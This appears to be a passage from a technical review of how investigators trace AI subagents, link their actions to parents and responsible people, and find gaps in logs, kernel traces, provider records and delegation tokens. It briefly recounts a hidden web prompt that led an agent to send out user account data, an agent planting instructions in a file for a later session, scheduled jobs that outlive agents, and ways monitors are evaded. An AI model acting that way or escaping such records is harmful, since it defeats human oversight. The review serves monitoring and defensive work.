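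Working out which subagents were still running was harder than finding their parents, because live subagents sometimes wrote nothing for more than a minute. The study measured the gaps between consecutive records in each transcript. Half were shorter than 2.7 seconds and 99% were shorter than 112 seconds, but the longest lasted 601 seconds before the subagent resumed. A monitor that marked subagents as dead after a minute of silence would have been wrong 257 times, nearly four times per run on average.

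Waiting longer than ten minutes would have avoided these errors on this machine. But it would make the display badly out of date for short-lived agents, because a subagent that crashed after 90 seconds would still appear to be running more than ten minutes later. The last message in a transcript can't be used to tell whether a subagent is still running, because all 70 transcripts ended with a text message from the model, and a subagent between two tool calls looks the same.

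The study solves this by looking in the parent's transcript for the result of the spawn call. If the result is there, its timestamp shows when the subagent finished. If not, the study counts the subagent as working while the main session's process is alive and as abandoned once that process has stopped. Checking the process requires information from the operating system and is only useful at the time. An investigator looking the next day can tell that a subagent never returned a result, but not whether it worked until the session closed or had crashed long before.

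This rule works for Claude Code sessions like these, where the result of the spawn call arrived when the subagent finished. It would fail in OpenClaw, where the spawn call returns immediately and a later announcement shows that the child has finished. In either product, a returned result shows that the run ended, but the subagent may not have done the job properly.

The study also looked at Codex, but found only one subagent among 44 transcripts. Codex gives a subagent its own ordinary transcript, with the parent's ID in the header. The parent's transcript contains events that mark when the subagent started and when the two interacted. The study found no event for the end of the run, but one example isn't enough to tell whether Codex never writes such an event or just hadn't in this case.

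### Tools that record more than the parent link

A parent link shows who started an agent but not what the agent did or why. Researchers have built several tools to record more, and these tools differ in what they mainly capture.

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package of the same name that records three kinds of event. *Operational* events are calls to the agent's own functions, with a summary of their inputs and results. *Cognitive* events are prompts, answers and any reasoning that the model writes in a recognisable format. *Contextual* events are the agent's interactions with websites, databases and files. All events share several fields, including a timestamp, a trace ID and a span ID, so an investigator can place a piece of written reasoning next to the database query that followed it.

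AgentTrace has some weaknesses for tracking agents that spawn other agents. It wraps the functions of one agent object, so the program would presumably have to wrap each new subagent too. The paper's list of common fields does not include a parent ID, and the nesting is recorded in the OpenTelemetry spans instead. If AgentTrace can't send those spans to the central store, it falls back to local files, which omit most contextual events by default. An investigator could therefore lose both the nesting and the record of outside actions in a network failure. AlSayyad and colleagues report no measurements of how complete the logs are or how much the recording slows an agent.

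PROV-AGENT (Souza et al., 2025) starts from the data that agents use and produce. It extends PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for recording which activity produced or used which item, to also cover an agent's prompts, model calls and tool calls. This suits an investigator who wants to trace a wrong figure or a damaged file back to whatever produced it, since a family tree would only narrow the search to a branch.

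Seyedghorban and colleagues focus on messages between agents. Their tool, llmmas-otel, records each message's sender, recipient and ID, with one span for sending and another for receiving. It can also store a short preview and a *hash*, a fingerprint computed from the text. An investigator without the full text can compare the hashes at both ends to check that the recipient got exactly what the sender wrote. A hash could also help match an orphan to the spawn call that contained its task, provided the orchestrator did not send the same wording to several agents.

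The same tool can deliberately cause faults, such as dropping a message or making a tool call time out, and it labels the affected spans. This lets developers learn what a particular failure looks like in a trace before a real one occurs. For instance, a dropped message should leave a sending span with no sign that the recipient processed it.

To test it, Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed one model call or one message by a second in 30 programming tasks, running each task five times. In a demonstration with two agents, the jobs took between 1.05 and 1.3 seconds longer on average. In ChatDev, a larger system of software-writing agents, they took an average of 48 seconds longer after a delayed model call and 59 seconds longer after a delayed message. The median increases were only about 14 and 7 seconds. Some of the increase may be ordinary variation, because agents often do the same task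 differently each time. The length of one run is a poor guide to the length of the next, so typical timings are not a sound basis for deciding which parent an orphan belongs to. The test did not measure whether the traces were complete.

### No common format

Anyone who combines logs from several products has to translate between them, and even the parent link takes a different form in each.

| Software | Parent link | What it identifies |
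| :- | :- | :- |
| OpenTelemetry | `parent_span_id` | an operation |
| Claude Code | `toolUseId`, plus `parentAgentId` for nested subagents | a tool call, and a run |
| Codex | `parent_thread_id` | the parent's thread |
| Drupal's AI modules | `provider_request_parent_id` | a request |
| AgentEnsemble, nested delegation | none, only a depth | nothing |

These values are easy to convert into one column, but they would still mean different things. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, concludes that records can have the same structure without having the same meaning. For example, an agent ID in Claude Code's companion files belongs to one subagent, while an agent ID in an OpenTelemetry span may belong to a stored configuration. A program that grouped records by agent ID would count the subagents correctly but merge all the runs of a stored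 configuration.

The survey compares logging methods by ten criteria, which cover where a method records, what it records and how. One criterion is whether the log includes the agent's permissions at the time. Another is whether the method captures messages and handoffs between agents, which explicitly excludes methods that record only local model and tool calls. A log could meet the criteria for prompts, results and timings and still be of little use for rebuilding the family tree.

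Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, list a unified trace format and lineage across several agents among the open problems. They reviewed 71 works and found no benchmark among the 25 entries in their catalogue that tests the whole chain from evidence to final action. There are many ways to record what agents do, but little evidence about which would let an investigator rebuild a large tree correctly.

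They also separate influence from support. A tool's output can lead an agent to act without justifying the action. Similarly, a line from A to B in a family tree shows that A started B, but B may have acted on something it later read on a web page.

### Why parts of the tree go missing

Even if nobody tampers with the logs, most large collections will have gaps, partly because of *sampling*. Storing every trace is expensive, so many companies keep only a fraction of them. The program that starts a trace usually decides whether to keep it and passes that decision on with the context, so that the other programs do the same. If the company keeps 10% of traces, the nightly code check will leave a complete record of its 41 runs on about one night in ten and nothing on the others. If the subagents have lost their context, each one starts its own trace, which is kept or dropped independently. About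 four of the 41 runs would then be kept on a typical night, with no links between them.

Some companies wait until traces are complete, then keep those that were slow or contained errors. This is sensible for fixing faults, but an agent that quickly deleted the wrong file without triggering an error message would be among the least likely to stay in the log.

Code that isn't set up to produce spans also leaves gaps. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time to connect, because someone has to find the right places to record, match the framework's operations to the conventions and keep up with changes. The project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the results. Sentry recommends starting with the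 orchestrator and recording each agent call as a child span. This order is good for lineage because only the orchestrator's spawn calls can reveal a missing run that had no children.

Crashes tend to remove a parent's span but leave those of its children. Tracing software normally sends a span to the store when the operation ends. If an agent's process dies halfway, its `invoke_agent` span never arrives, but the store may still hold spans for subagents and tool calls that had already finished, with links to the missing parent. Run C in the example could have disappeared this way. AgentTrace reduces the problem by writing one event when a function starts and another when it finishes, so a crash leaves a start without a finish. Transcripts written line by line have a similar advantage.

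Recording can also stop while the agents keep running. A November post in OpenTelemetry's *Posts in 2026* (2026) points out that an empty dashboard may mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. If there are no spans for the nightly code check, the job may not have run, or 41 agents may have run without being recorded. The model provider's bill for that night would help show which happened.

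Finally, companies delete old records, and they often keep different kinds for different periods. Claude Code removes transcripts after 30 days by default, but a separate trace store might keep its records for 90. An investigator who starts work in the sixth week after a run could then still see when a reviewer agent ran and which orchestrator started it, but the transcript showing its instructions and the lines it changed would be gone.

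## What do compute traces show that orchestrator logs do not?

An orchestrator's log contains only what the agent software reports. If an agent runs a script that opens a file the agent never mentioned, the log will show the command but not the file. A *compute trace* is a record made below the agent software, by the container system, the operating system, the network, the model server or the chip. It may show that a program deleted a file at 02:10:41, but usually not which agent caused the deletion.

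*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) treats orchestrator logs and compute traces as separate evidence. A command can appear in a transcript without having run, and a trace of a process contacting a website doesn't show which agent was responsible.

| Layer | What it records | Who usually holds it | Can it separate agent runs? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Containers | starts, stops, restarts, resource use | the company or its cloud provider | if each run has its own container |
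| Processes and kernel | programs started, files opened, connections made | whoever runs the machine | if each run has its own process, and sometimes otherwise |
| Network | addresses, times, amounts of data | the company or its cloud provider | rarely |
| Model requests | account, time, model, sometimes the text | the model provider, or the company's own gateway | often, if the text survives |
| Token billing | tokens used by an account or key | the model provider and its customer | no |
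| GPUs | load, memory and power of each chip | the data centre's operator | almost never |

### Containers and Kubernetes

A *container* is an isolated environment for a program, with its own files and list of processes. Kubernetes, a widely used program, starts containers across a group of machines, restarts them when they fail and adds more when demand rises. It records these changes as events, but by default deletes them after an hour. An investigator who arrives the next morning will find no events from the nightly code check unless somebody copied them elsewhere.

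Containers are a good way to tell runs apart if each run has its own. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, gave every agent session its own container and attached a tracer to the first process inside. The tracer follows that process's descendants, which can't include a process from another container. In ten trials with three sessions running at once, the tracers recorded 8,240 events, and none appeared in another session's log.

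Container records don't help distinguish agents that share a container. The 41 agents in the nightly code check share a process, so the records would show only one container starting and stopping. King and colleagues left open much the same problem, which is how to assign events to individual tool calls within a session.

Kubernetes can also keep an audit log of requests to change the system. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), this log can show which agents restart or scale up together, and an attacker could use it to work out a company's workflows. An investigator could do the same, but restarting or scaling up together is weaker evidence than a parent link, because two agents that restart together may just share a machine.

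### Short processes and the kernel

Many monitoring programs *poll*, meaning they list the running processes at fixed intervals. Wong and Chen measured how many short processes polling misses on a Linux machine. They started a child process at a random moment, 30 times for each combination of lifetime and polling interval. The last column below shows the result of the formula for periodic scans, lifetime divided by interval.

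| Typical lifetime of the child | Polling interval | Found, out of 30 | Expected |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 | 25 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 | 1 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 | 18 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 | 16 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 | 30 |

The formula works fairly well except at the fastest setting, where delays in the machine probably made the real gaps longer than 20 milliseconds.

A missed process can also cause a false match. ExecWeave links a command in an agent's log to a process only if exactly one suitable process appears in the records. If the right process is missing and a similar one from another agent is present, ExecWeave can link the command to the wrong process. Wong and Chen confirmed this by deliberately removing the right process.

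Kernel tracing records processes that start and end between polls. The *kernel* is the core of the operating system, and programs need it to start a process, open a file or use the network. On Linux, *eBPF* lets an administrator attach small programs to these events, after the kernel has checked that they are safe to run. A process then leaves a record however briefly it runs. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of the load that agents put on machines, uses kernel tracing to catch short-lived processes that periodic samples of container resource use miss.

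A tool that detects every process still can't distinguish agents that share one. When Wong and Chen recorded a real job in AutoGen, a framework for teams of agents, all three agents in the record traced back to the same process. To tell them apart, a tool also needs information from their conversations.

### AgentSight and its successors

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that combines kernel events with the text that passes between an agent and its model. This text is encrypted on the network, but eBPF can copy it on the agent's machine before encryption or after decryption. The tool also builds a tree of all the processes that the agent starts.

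AgentSight then links a model's answer to a later event by checking whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether a file name, web address or command from the answer reappears in the event. A second language model searches the combined record for anything suspicious.

In one case study, a software project's instructions led a programming agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent a file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence in 521 events, which it merged into 37. In another case study, AgentSight tracked six Claude Code subagents, and its 3,153 merged events showed that some subagents were waiting for files that others had locked. Zheng and colleagues did not measure how many events AgentSight assigned to the right subagent or how many attacks it would miss.

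A half-second window misses anything an agent schedules for later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore attaches a label to each new prompt. The label passes from a process to its children, to any file they write, and to any program that later opens the file. In the first test, an agent set up a scheduled job that ran after the agent had stopped. The system's scheduler had started the job, so it was outside AgentSight's process tree, but AgentLoupe traced it to the original conversation.

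In the second test, an agent wrote an instruction into a file, and an agent in a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. An orchestrator's log would have no parent link between them, because neither agent started the other.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also marks files, but without reading model traffic. Cui and colleagues ran one scripted task 30 times in each of four set-ups, and their tool rebuilt the expected chain all 120 times. In one step, an unrelated program read a file that the agent's script had written and renamed. Langfuse, which records agents' activity from inside the application, did not record that step. But Cui and colleagues had designed the task and knew what chain to expect, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the tool would do with unfamiliar agents.

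Labels can also spread too far or be lost. Agent-Warden links a parent to its finished child's activity even if the parent ignored the result, and it loses its file labels when the machine restarts. AgentLoupe limits the spread by starting a new label with each independent prompt, but Bao and colleagues have not measured how many false links it makes or how many real ones it misses.

The tests of running time are more thorough, though they used different workloads:

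| Tool | Workload | Repetitions | Extra time |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| AgentSight | Claude Code on three programming tasks | 3 | 0.4–4.9% |
| AgentSight, as measured by Bao and colleagues | Claude Code on three similar tasks | 5 | 1.7–4.5% |
| AgentLoupe | the same three tasks | 5 | 4.5–8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | repeated bursts of starting programs and handling files | 90 | 0.2–3.5% |
| ExecWeave, polling | three programs that mostly handle files and start processes | 10–30 | 62–409% |

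Most companies would probably accept a few per cent of extra running time. The small differences between AgentSight and AgentLoupe are less certain because agents' running times vary so much. With its labels switched off, AgentLoupe even appeared to make one task run 0.1% faster than it did without monitoring. ExecWeave's polling appears to slow programs down a lot, but its test programs did little except the kind of work it monitors. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would presumably slow down less.

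### Does kernel evidence help to catch attacks?

King and colleagues have the best data on detection. They collected 4,047 agent sessions, some of which included an attack, and gave ten detectors the kernel trace, the application's records (including the transcript), or both. They scored each detector by how reliably it ranked malicious sessions above harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

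When a tool secretly copied passwords or keys into a log file, the average score was 0.59 with the application's records and 0.98 with the kernel trace, because the copying never appeared in the transcript. For attacks that planted misleading text in documents the agent looked up, the average score was higher with the application's records (0.91) than with the kernel trace (0.70). All ten detectors got their best overall score on familiar kinds of attack when they used both sources, and seven of the ten also did so on kinds missing from their training data.

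King and colleagues' method may favour kernel evidence somewhat, because for 70 of the 141 attack designs they counted an attack as successful only if its effect appeared in the kernel trace. The detectors classified whole sessions, so a correct alarm would not show which of several subagents was responsible.

### Network flows

A *flow record* lists the two addresses in a connection, the time and the amount of data, but not the content. If 40 reviewer agents on one server call the same model, the flow records show traffic between the same two addresses. Counting connections doesn't give the number of agents either, because software often reuses one connection for many calls.

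Even deciding whether a program is an agent can be difficult. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested a simple rule on a Windows laptop that flags any program that holds an encrypted connection and runs commands. They wrote three "behavioural twins", which acted exactly like their test agents except that they contacted an ordinary service, such as a software catalogue, instead of a model. Two versions of the rule flagged all three twins and a routine software installation.

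Canale and Soulis's own detector also checks which service the program is contacting. With ordinary user rights, it found 10 of 12 test agents in all five runs and the other two in three of the five. It flagged none of nine harmless programs. Canale and Soulis had corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results from the same tests, so it might do worse on new cases.

The detector often missed brief activity. It missed an agent that ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan, and only about one scan in three found an agent that made occasional calls. For some major providers, it could identify the service only while Windows temporarily stored the service's name, which it did for one to five minutes, but the detector normally scans once an hour. It also missed an agent that sent its requests through an unlisted relay, a server that passes them on to the model provider.

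### Model requests and token bills

The model provider's request log can come much closer to separating runs, because agent software normally resends the whole conversation with every call. One run therefore leaves a chain of requests, each beginning with the text of the one before.

Suppose two reviewers use the same key at the same moment. The first request contains instructions for checking file A, and the second contains instructions for checking file B. A third request starts with the text about file A, then adds the model's first answer and a test result. This request must continue the first run, which the shared key alone could not show.

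The text can also reveal an agent's parent, because an orchestrator's later requests include its earlier spawn calls, and each call contains the task that appears at the start of a child's first request. Later requests also include tool results, so a provider that kept the text might be able to rebuild most of a transcript that the company had lost, although it would not see anything a tool did but didn't report.

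Several things can defeat this method:

- **Shared keys.** If many people's agents use one key, the provider can't tell from the account whose agent made a request.
- **Reused contexts.** The first requests from several forks of one conversation may be nearly identical. When Claude Code restarts a stalled agent from the same prompt, the log may look as if two agents had the same task.
- **Shortened contexts.** If the software replaces a long conversation with a summary, the next request no longer begins with the old text, and one run can look like two.
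- **Missing text.** Times and token counts alone are seldom enough to sort out 40 similar runs that overlap.

Text is often missing. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the documentation of four large providers as of May 2026. OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and customers could arrange for it to exclude their content from the logs or retain no data. Google's standard period was 90 days. A company can keep its own copy for longer by sending all its requests through a *gateway*, a server that forwards and logs them.

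Companies usually keep token counts for longer because they need them for billing. All four providers report the tokens used by each request, and most separately list tokens used for reasoning or reused from earlier requests. A bill that combines these counts for a whole account doesn't show individual runs, but comparing the total with a log can still show whether the log is roughly complete.

Suppose a reviewer uses 30,000 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 10,000. Forty reviewers should use about 1.2 million tokens. If their use varies independently, the standard deviation of the total is 10,000 × √40, or about 63,000. One reviewer missing from the log would add 30,000 tokens to the measured total, well within normal variation. Ten would add 300,000, nearly five standard deviations, which is large enough to notice.

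### Why GPU records rarely identify an agent

Activity on GPUs, the chips that run most large models, is even harder to link to an individual agent. At each step, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes about as long for one request as for several. The server therefore groups requests from many agents, and often from many customers, into a *batch*. In a batch of 64 requests, each step adds one token (a word or part of a word) to each of the 64 answers.

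The chip's meters record the load, memory use and power for the whole batch, so they can't show that three of the 64 requests came from reviewers. Requests constantly join and leave the batch, and a reviewer's next call may go to another chip. While a reviewer waits for a test to finish, it uses no GPU.

The serving software needs a list of the requests in each batch, but a copy of that list would be a request log. None of the four providers in Ansari's review offered a record of each request's energy use. To produce one, the server would have to use the same list to divide the chip's total energy use among the requests.

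GPU records are more useful when a company runs its own model on its own chips. If the chips were busy from 02:10 to 02:40 and the orchestrator's log shows no agents running then, either the log is incomplete or someone else was using the chips. If only one agent was running, the bursts of GPU activity should match the model calls in its transcript.

### Estimating how many runs escaped both records

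Two incomplete records can be used to estimate what both missed. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and check how many animals in the next catch are marked.

Suppose each agent run has its own container. The orchestrator's log lists 400 runs and the container records list 380, with 360 runs in both. That leaves 40 runs only in the log and 20 only in the container records, so an investigator using both sources can see 420 runs.

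The container records include 360 of the 400 runs in the log, or 90%. If they also caught 90% of all the runs, the total must be 380 / 0.9, or about 422. The usual formula gives the same answer:

400 × 380 / 360 ≈ 422

About two runs would then have been missing from both records. This estimate assumes that a run missing from the log is as likely to be in the container records as any other run. Short runs probably break that assumption, because an agent that crashes in its first second may appear in neither record.

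The same three counts could come from a job with 500 runs:

| | True number | In the orchestrator's log | In the container records | In both |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Long runs | 380 | 380 | 356 | 356 |
| Very short runs | 120 | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| All runs | 500 | 400 | 380 | 360 |

Here the container records include 90% of the runs in the log but only 20 of the 100 outside it. The estimate is still 422, which implies that two runs are missing from both records, when 80 actually are.

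If the records show how long each run lasted, the investigator can estimate the number of long and short runs separately. The long runs give 380 × 356 / 356 = 380 and the short runs give 20 × 24 / 4 = 120, for the correct total of 500. But the estimate for short runs depends on just four matches. With three matches it would be 160, and with six it would be 80. Grouping cannot account for runs that could never appear in one of the records, such as agents on an unmonitored laptop.

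Missed matches raise the estimate. If the two records use different identifiers and the investigator fails to match 20 of the 360 shared runs, the formula gives 400 × 380 / 340, or about 447. The investigator should therefore treat 422 as a rough check rather than as the number of runs, but can say firmly that at least 420 runs took place, provided the matching is right.

### Providers as an outside check

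A company under investigation may withhold its records or may have lost them. Its cloud and model providers keep their own records, which the company can't easily change. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments use the firms that supply computing power as intermediaries. These firms would secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers report and sometimes cut off customers who break the rules.

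Heim and colleagues argued that a cloud provider can probably use billing and basic hardware measurements to tell whether a large customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing power the work took, without reading the customer's data. Verifying details such as the training data would require access to the customer's code or data.

The proposal by Heim and colleagues would be of limited use for counting subagents. It targets customers who use enormous amounts of computing power, and it excludes services that sell access to a ready-made model, which many companies use to run their agents. A cloud provider would see that a customer was running a model at scale, but not whether the work came from ten agents or ten thousand. Customers could also avoid notice by splitting their work across several providers. The US executive order that Heim and colleagues used as their main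 example has since been revoked.

Ansari focuses on individual model requests. He examines 20 monitoring and control methods and rates 15 as already using commercial technology, including token counts for each request and logs tied to a customer's account. This rating only means that the technology is in use, and he found no method adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

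Model providers could also help trace a particular agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes that an investigator place distinctive text where the agent will read it and note the time. The provider then searches for that text in a narrow window of its logs, rather than across millions of simultaneous sessions, and produces a ranked list of possible matches. The agent must still be active or return later, so this method cannot trace a subagent that ran only for 90 seconds last night.

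The main objection is privacy. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users far more than monitoring a few large training runs. Agents' requests can contain source code, medical records or passwords, and logging them creates another place they can leak from. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* gives the example of one agent writing customer data to a container log that another agent's monitoring system then reads. AgentSight carries a similar risk because it copies the agent's conversations before they are encrypted.

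Heim and colleagues suggest giving regulators summary figures on request and keeping detailed records confidential unless an investigation or court case needs them. A provider could report how many requests and tokens an account used in one night without revealing any text, and an auditor could use those totals to check whether the company's log was roughly complete. To separate the agents' runs, though, the auditor would usually need the text. *Confidential computing*, which uses protected hardware to prove facts about a program without exposing its data, might eventually reduce this conflict between confidentiality and auditing. None of the four providers in Ansari's review offered it through their ordinary model service.

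Self-hosted models are harder to monitor from outside. When a company downloads an open model and runs it on rented machines, no model provider has a record of its requests, although the cloud provider can still measure how much it uses the chips. If the company also owns the machines, it holds all the records, and an outsider has no others to compare them with.

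## How can an action be tied to one agent and to a responsible person?

Suppose one of the 40 reviewers in the nightly code check deletes half of a billing file. To find out who is responsible, an investigator has to connect the deletion to one agent run, that run to the parent that gave it the task, and the parent to a person or an organisation. Security staff call this *attribution*. The orchestrator's log can usually connect a run to its parent. Connecting the deletion to a run, and the whole job to a person, depends largely on credentials, because a credential is often all an outside service records about an agent.

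### What a shared credential hides

The repository's access log shows the time, the change and the account, but all 41 agents share that account. If the orchestrator told only reviewer 17 to check the billing file, reviewer 17 is the obvious suspect. But an agent that damages files may well have strayed from its task, so another agent could have made the change. A transcript with a matching command in the same second as the change would be much better evidence, if it was kept.

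In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) argue that orchestrators commonly pass one broad credential unchanged to their subagents. They ran a test in LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of these three agent frameworks restricts a subagent's access or ties its actions to a chain of delegation. The authorization rules of MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, are somewhat better because they limit each token to one server, but they don't record delegation between agents. Dantuluri and Sundi both work for VotalAI, which sells a product to fill this gap. Their finding is still plausible, since none of the three frameworks claims to be an access-control system.

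### An identity for every run

A *workload identity* lets a running program prove which program it is. SPIFFE, an open standard for these identities, gives each program a name, such as `spiffe://example.com/check-88/reviewer-17`, and a signed document containing that name. The program proves its identity by using a private key that matches the document.

*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a new ID for every execution of a short-lived agent, even one that lasts only seconds, and for every fork. In *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, Artis (2026) describes his own design, in which the SPIFFE name includes the orchestrator, the task and the individual run, and the system never reuses a name. If the repository logged these names, its log would show which run performed the deletion.

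This is harder when agents share a process. SPIRE, which implements the standard, checks a program before giving it an identity, for example by using the operating system to identify the process that made the request. The 41 agents in the code check share one process, so this check can't distinguish reviewer 17 from reviewer 18. The orchestrator's software would have to assign the identities itself, and an investigator would have to trust that it hadn't mixed them up. Running each reviewer in its own container avoids the problem, but the company then has to start 40 containers.

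### Tokens that expire within minutes

A *token* is a piece of data, usually signed, that a program presents to a service to show what the program may do. The permissions a token grants are its *scope*. Most tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who has a copy, so a log entry with reviewer 17's bearer token shows only that the sender had a copy. A token can instead be tied to the agent's private key, so a stolen copy is useless without that key.

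Artis's design ties tokens to keys and has them expire after five minutes by default. An agent can renew its token a limited number of times but can't add permissions, and the system logs every renewal. If a reviewer agent finished after 90 seconds and nobody cancelled its token, the token would remain valid for another three and a half minutes, or thirteen and a half if it had been issued for 15 minutes.

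Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft and shorten the period an investigator has to search, but they don't identify who used them. If forty reviewer agents share a token that expires in five minutes, they are as hard to tell apart as if they shared a permanent password.

### One chain: Ana, the orchestrator and reviewer 17

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. An *authorization server* issues the tokens that grant this access. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) describes how a program can exchange one token for another, and distinguishes two results. With *impersonation*, a service that receives the new token can't distinguish the program from the user. With *delegation*, the token names the user in a field called `sub` (subject) and the program acting for the user in a field called `act` (actor).

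Suppose Ana, an engineer, starts the code check herself at 14:10.

1. Ana logs in, and the server issues a token with her name in `sub`.
2. The orchestrator sends the server Ana's token and proof of its own identity. The server returns a token that names Ana as the subject and the orchestrator as the actor.
3. The orchestrator spawns reviewer 17. It sends the server its own token and proof of the reviewer's identity, and the server returns a token for the reviewer.

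| Token | `sub` | `act` | Scope | Lifetime |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Ana's | Ana | none | the whole repository | 1 hour |
| Orchestrator's | Ana | the orchestrator | the 40 changed files | 15 minutes |
| Reviewer's | Ana | reviewer 17, with the orchestrator nested inside | `billing.py` | 5 minutes |

The main fields of the reviewer's token would look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
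  "scope": "write:billing.py",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.com/check-88/reviewer-17",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://example.com/check-88/orchestrator"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` field contains the current actor, and earlier actors are nested inside it. If the repository logs these fields, the investigator can identify the run that deleted the text, the parent that delegated the task and the person they acted for. If it logs only `sub`, the log names Ana as the person who deleted half the billing file and doesn't identify the agents involved.

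The real code check starts on a schedule at ten past two, when nobody is logged in. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, notes that agents often act long after any human interaction. The token's subject might then be a service account, and the investigator would have to look up who owns the account, perhaps in a registry.

Token exchange also lets the server's operator decide whether to issue tokens that name both parties. A service must ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request, so the orchestrator's entry is only informational. If one program exchanges tokens twice, its name can appear twice in the chain, and the standard doesn't specify whether to merge the entries. Cancelling the orchestrator's token does not automatically cancel the reviewer's.

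### Chains in which permissions can only narrow

In this example, the reviewer's scope is narrower than the orchestrator's only because somebody configured the server that way. *Bounded Agents* (2026) says that recording a delegation chain "is not the same as attenuating it", where attenuating means reducing the permissions at each step.

Some token formats make it impossible to widen permissions. In one of them, called a macaroon, each restriction goes into a *keyed hash*, a calculation that is easy to do forwards but practically impossible to reverse. Here *H* is the hash and *k* is a secret key that only the issuer of the token and the service checking it know:

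```
s0 = H(k,  "Ana's grant")
s1 = H(s0, "only the 40 changed files")
s2 = H(s1, "only billing.py, until 14:15")
```

The orchestrator has s1. It adds the last restriction, calculates s2 and gives the reviewer the three pieces of text together with s2. To remove the last restriction, the reviewer would need s1, which it can't calculate from s2. The repository has *k*, so it can redo the calculation and check that the result is s2. The orchestrator did not have to contact a server to add the restriction.

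A basic macaroon doesn't show who added a restriction, because anyone who had s1 could have added it. Artis therefore has each parent sign a record of whom it authorised, when and with what scope. The repository can check these signatures itself, and the investigator can use them as evidence of each delegation without relying on the orchestrator's log.

Dantuluri and Sundi compared the existing standards from their specifications. These are three of their eight criteria:

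| Mechanism | Traces authority to a human grant | Permissions can only narrow | Stolen token is useless |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| OAuth 2.1 | partly | partly | no |
| OAuth token exchange | yes | partly | no |
| SPIFFE | partly | no | yes |
| Macaroons and Biscuit, a similar format | yes | yes | partly |
| MCP's authorization rules | partly | no | partly |

No standard does everything, so a company has to combine several. *AIP* (2026) similarly found that none of the approaches it surveyed met more than four of its own seven requirements. The paper proposes a new protocol that joins identity, permissions and a record of delegation in one token.

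Dantuluri and Sundi also built a small program that combines these ideas and simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker controlled a subagent. With a shared bearer credential, the subagent could take all 8,100 actions in the environment. With narrowed tokens, it could take an average of 1.5. That average mostly reflects how small a task they gave each subagent, so a real company shouldn't expect the same ratio. The more useful result is that, with narrowed tokens, the subagent's reach depended on its task rather than on the size of the environment.

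Somebody still has to choose the right permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model may make this choice, in which case the signatures stop a subagent from widening its permissions but don't stop the orchestrator's model from granting too many. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of a token that lets an agent read documents and send email, and so doesn't prevent it from emailing a confidential document to an outsider.

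### The proposals by Chan and colleagues

Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, was the lead author of three papers on identifying agents. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed agent identifiers alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier could show only that an agent was involved, or it could show which one. It could come with an agent card listing the agent's user, developer, tools and goals, and whether a person or another agent had deployed it. The researchers warned that nobody had a way to tell when an agent had created a subagent, which would make it hard to stop all the subagents.

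In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed an ID for each *instance* of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session. The ID identifies both the system and the instance, and can link to other information, including past incidents and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants. In their example, an agent creates subagents at several AI companies to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each subagent's ID with its call, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues claim only that the IDs could save time, because internet addresses might lead the police to the same person.

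They also considered how people might cheat. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one in a company's name, or attach somebody else's genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption prevents alteration, and digital signatures prevent forgery. To prevent misuse of genuine IDs, the company running an agent has to bind that agent's ID to each output. A user could also avoid an ancestor link by copying the text of an old session into a new one by hand.

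Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, distinguished agent IDs from *identity binding*, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compared this to a licence plate, which connects a car to a driver through a registry. They also proposed certificates for properties such as an agent's tools or level of autonomy, but warned that certifiers can be careless. One firm that certified websites' privacy policies often made no checks, and the sites it certified were less trustworthy on average than uncertified sites.

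Chan, Wei and colleagues observed that an OAuth token can't link subagents to the agent that created them, or track an agent from one service to another. This is true of ordinary tokens, but nested `act` fields, in the standard since 2020, can link a subagent to its parent if every server along the way preserves them. Tracking one agent across unrelated companies is still mostly unsolved.

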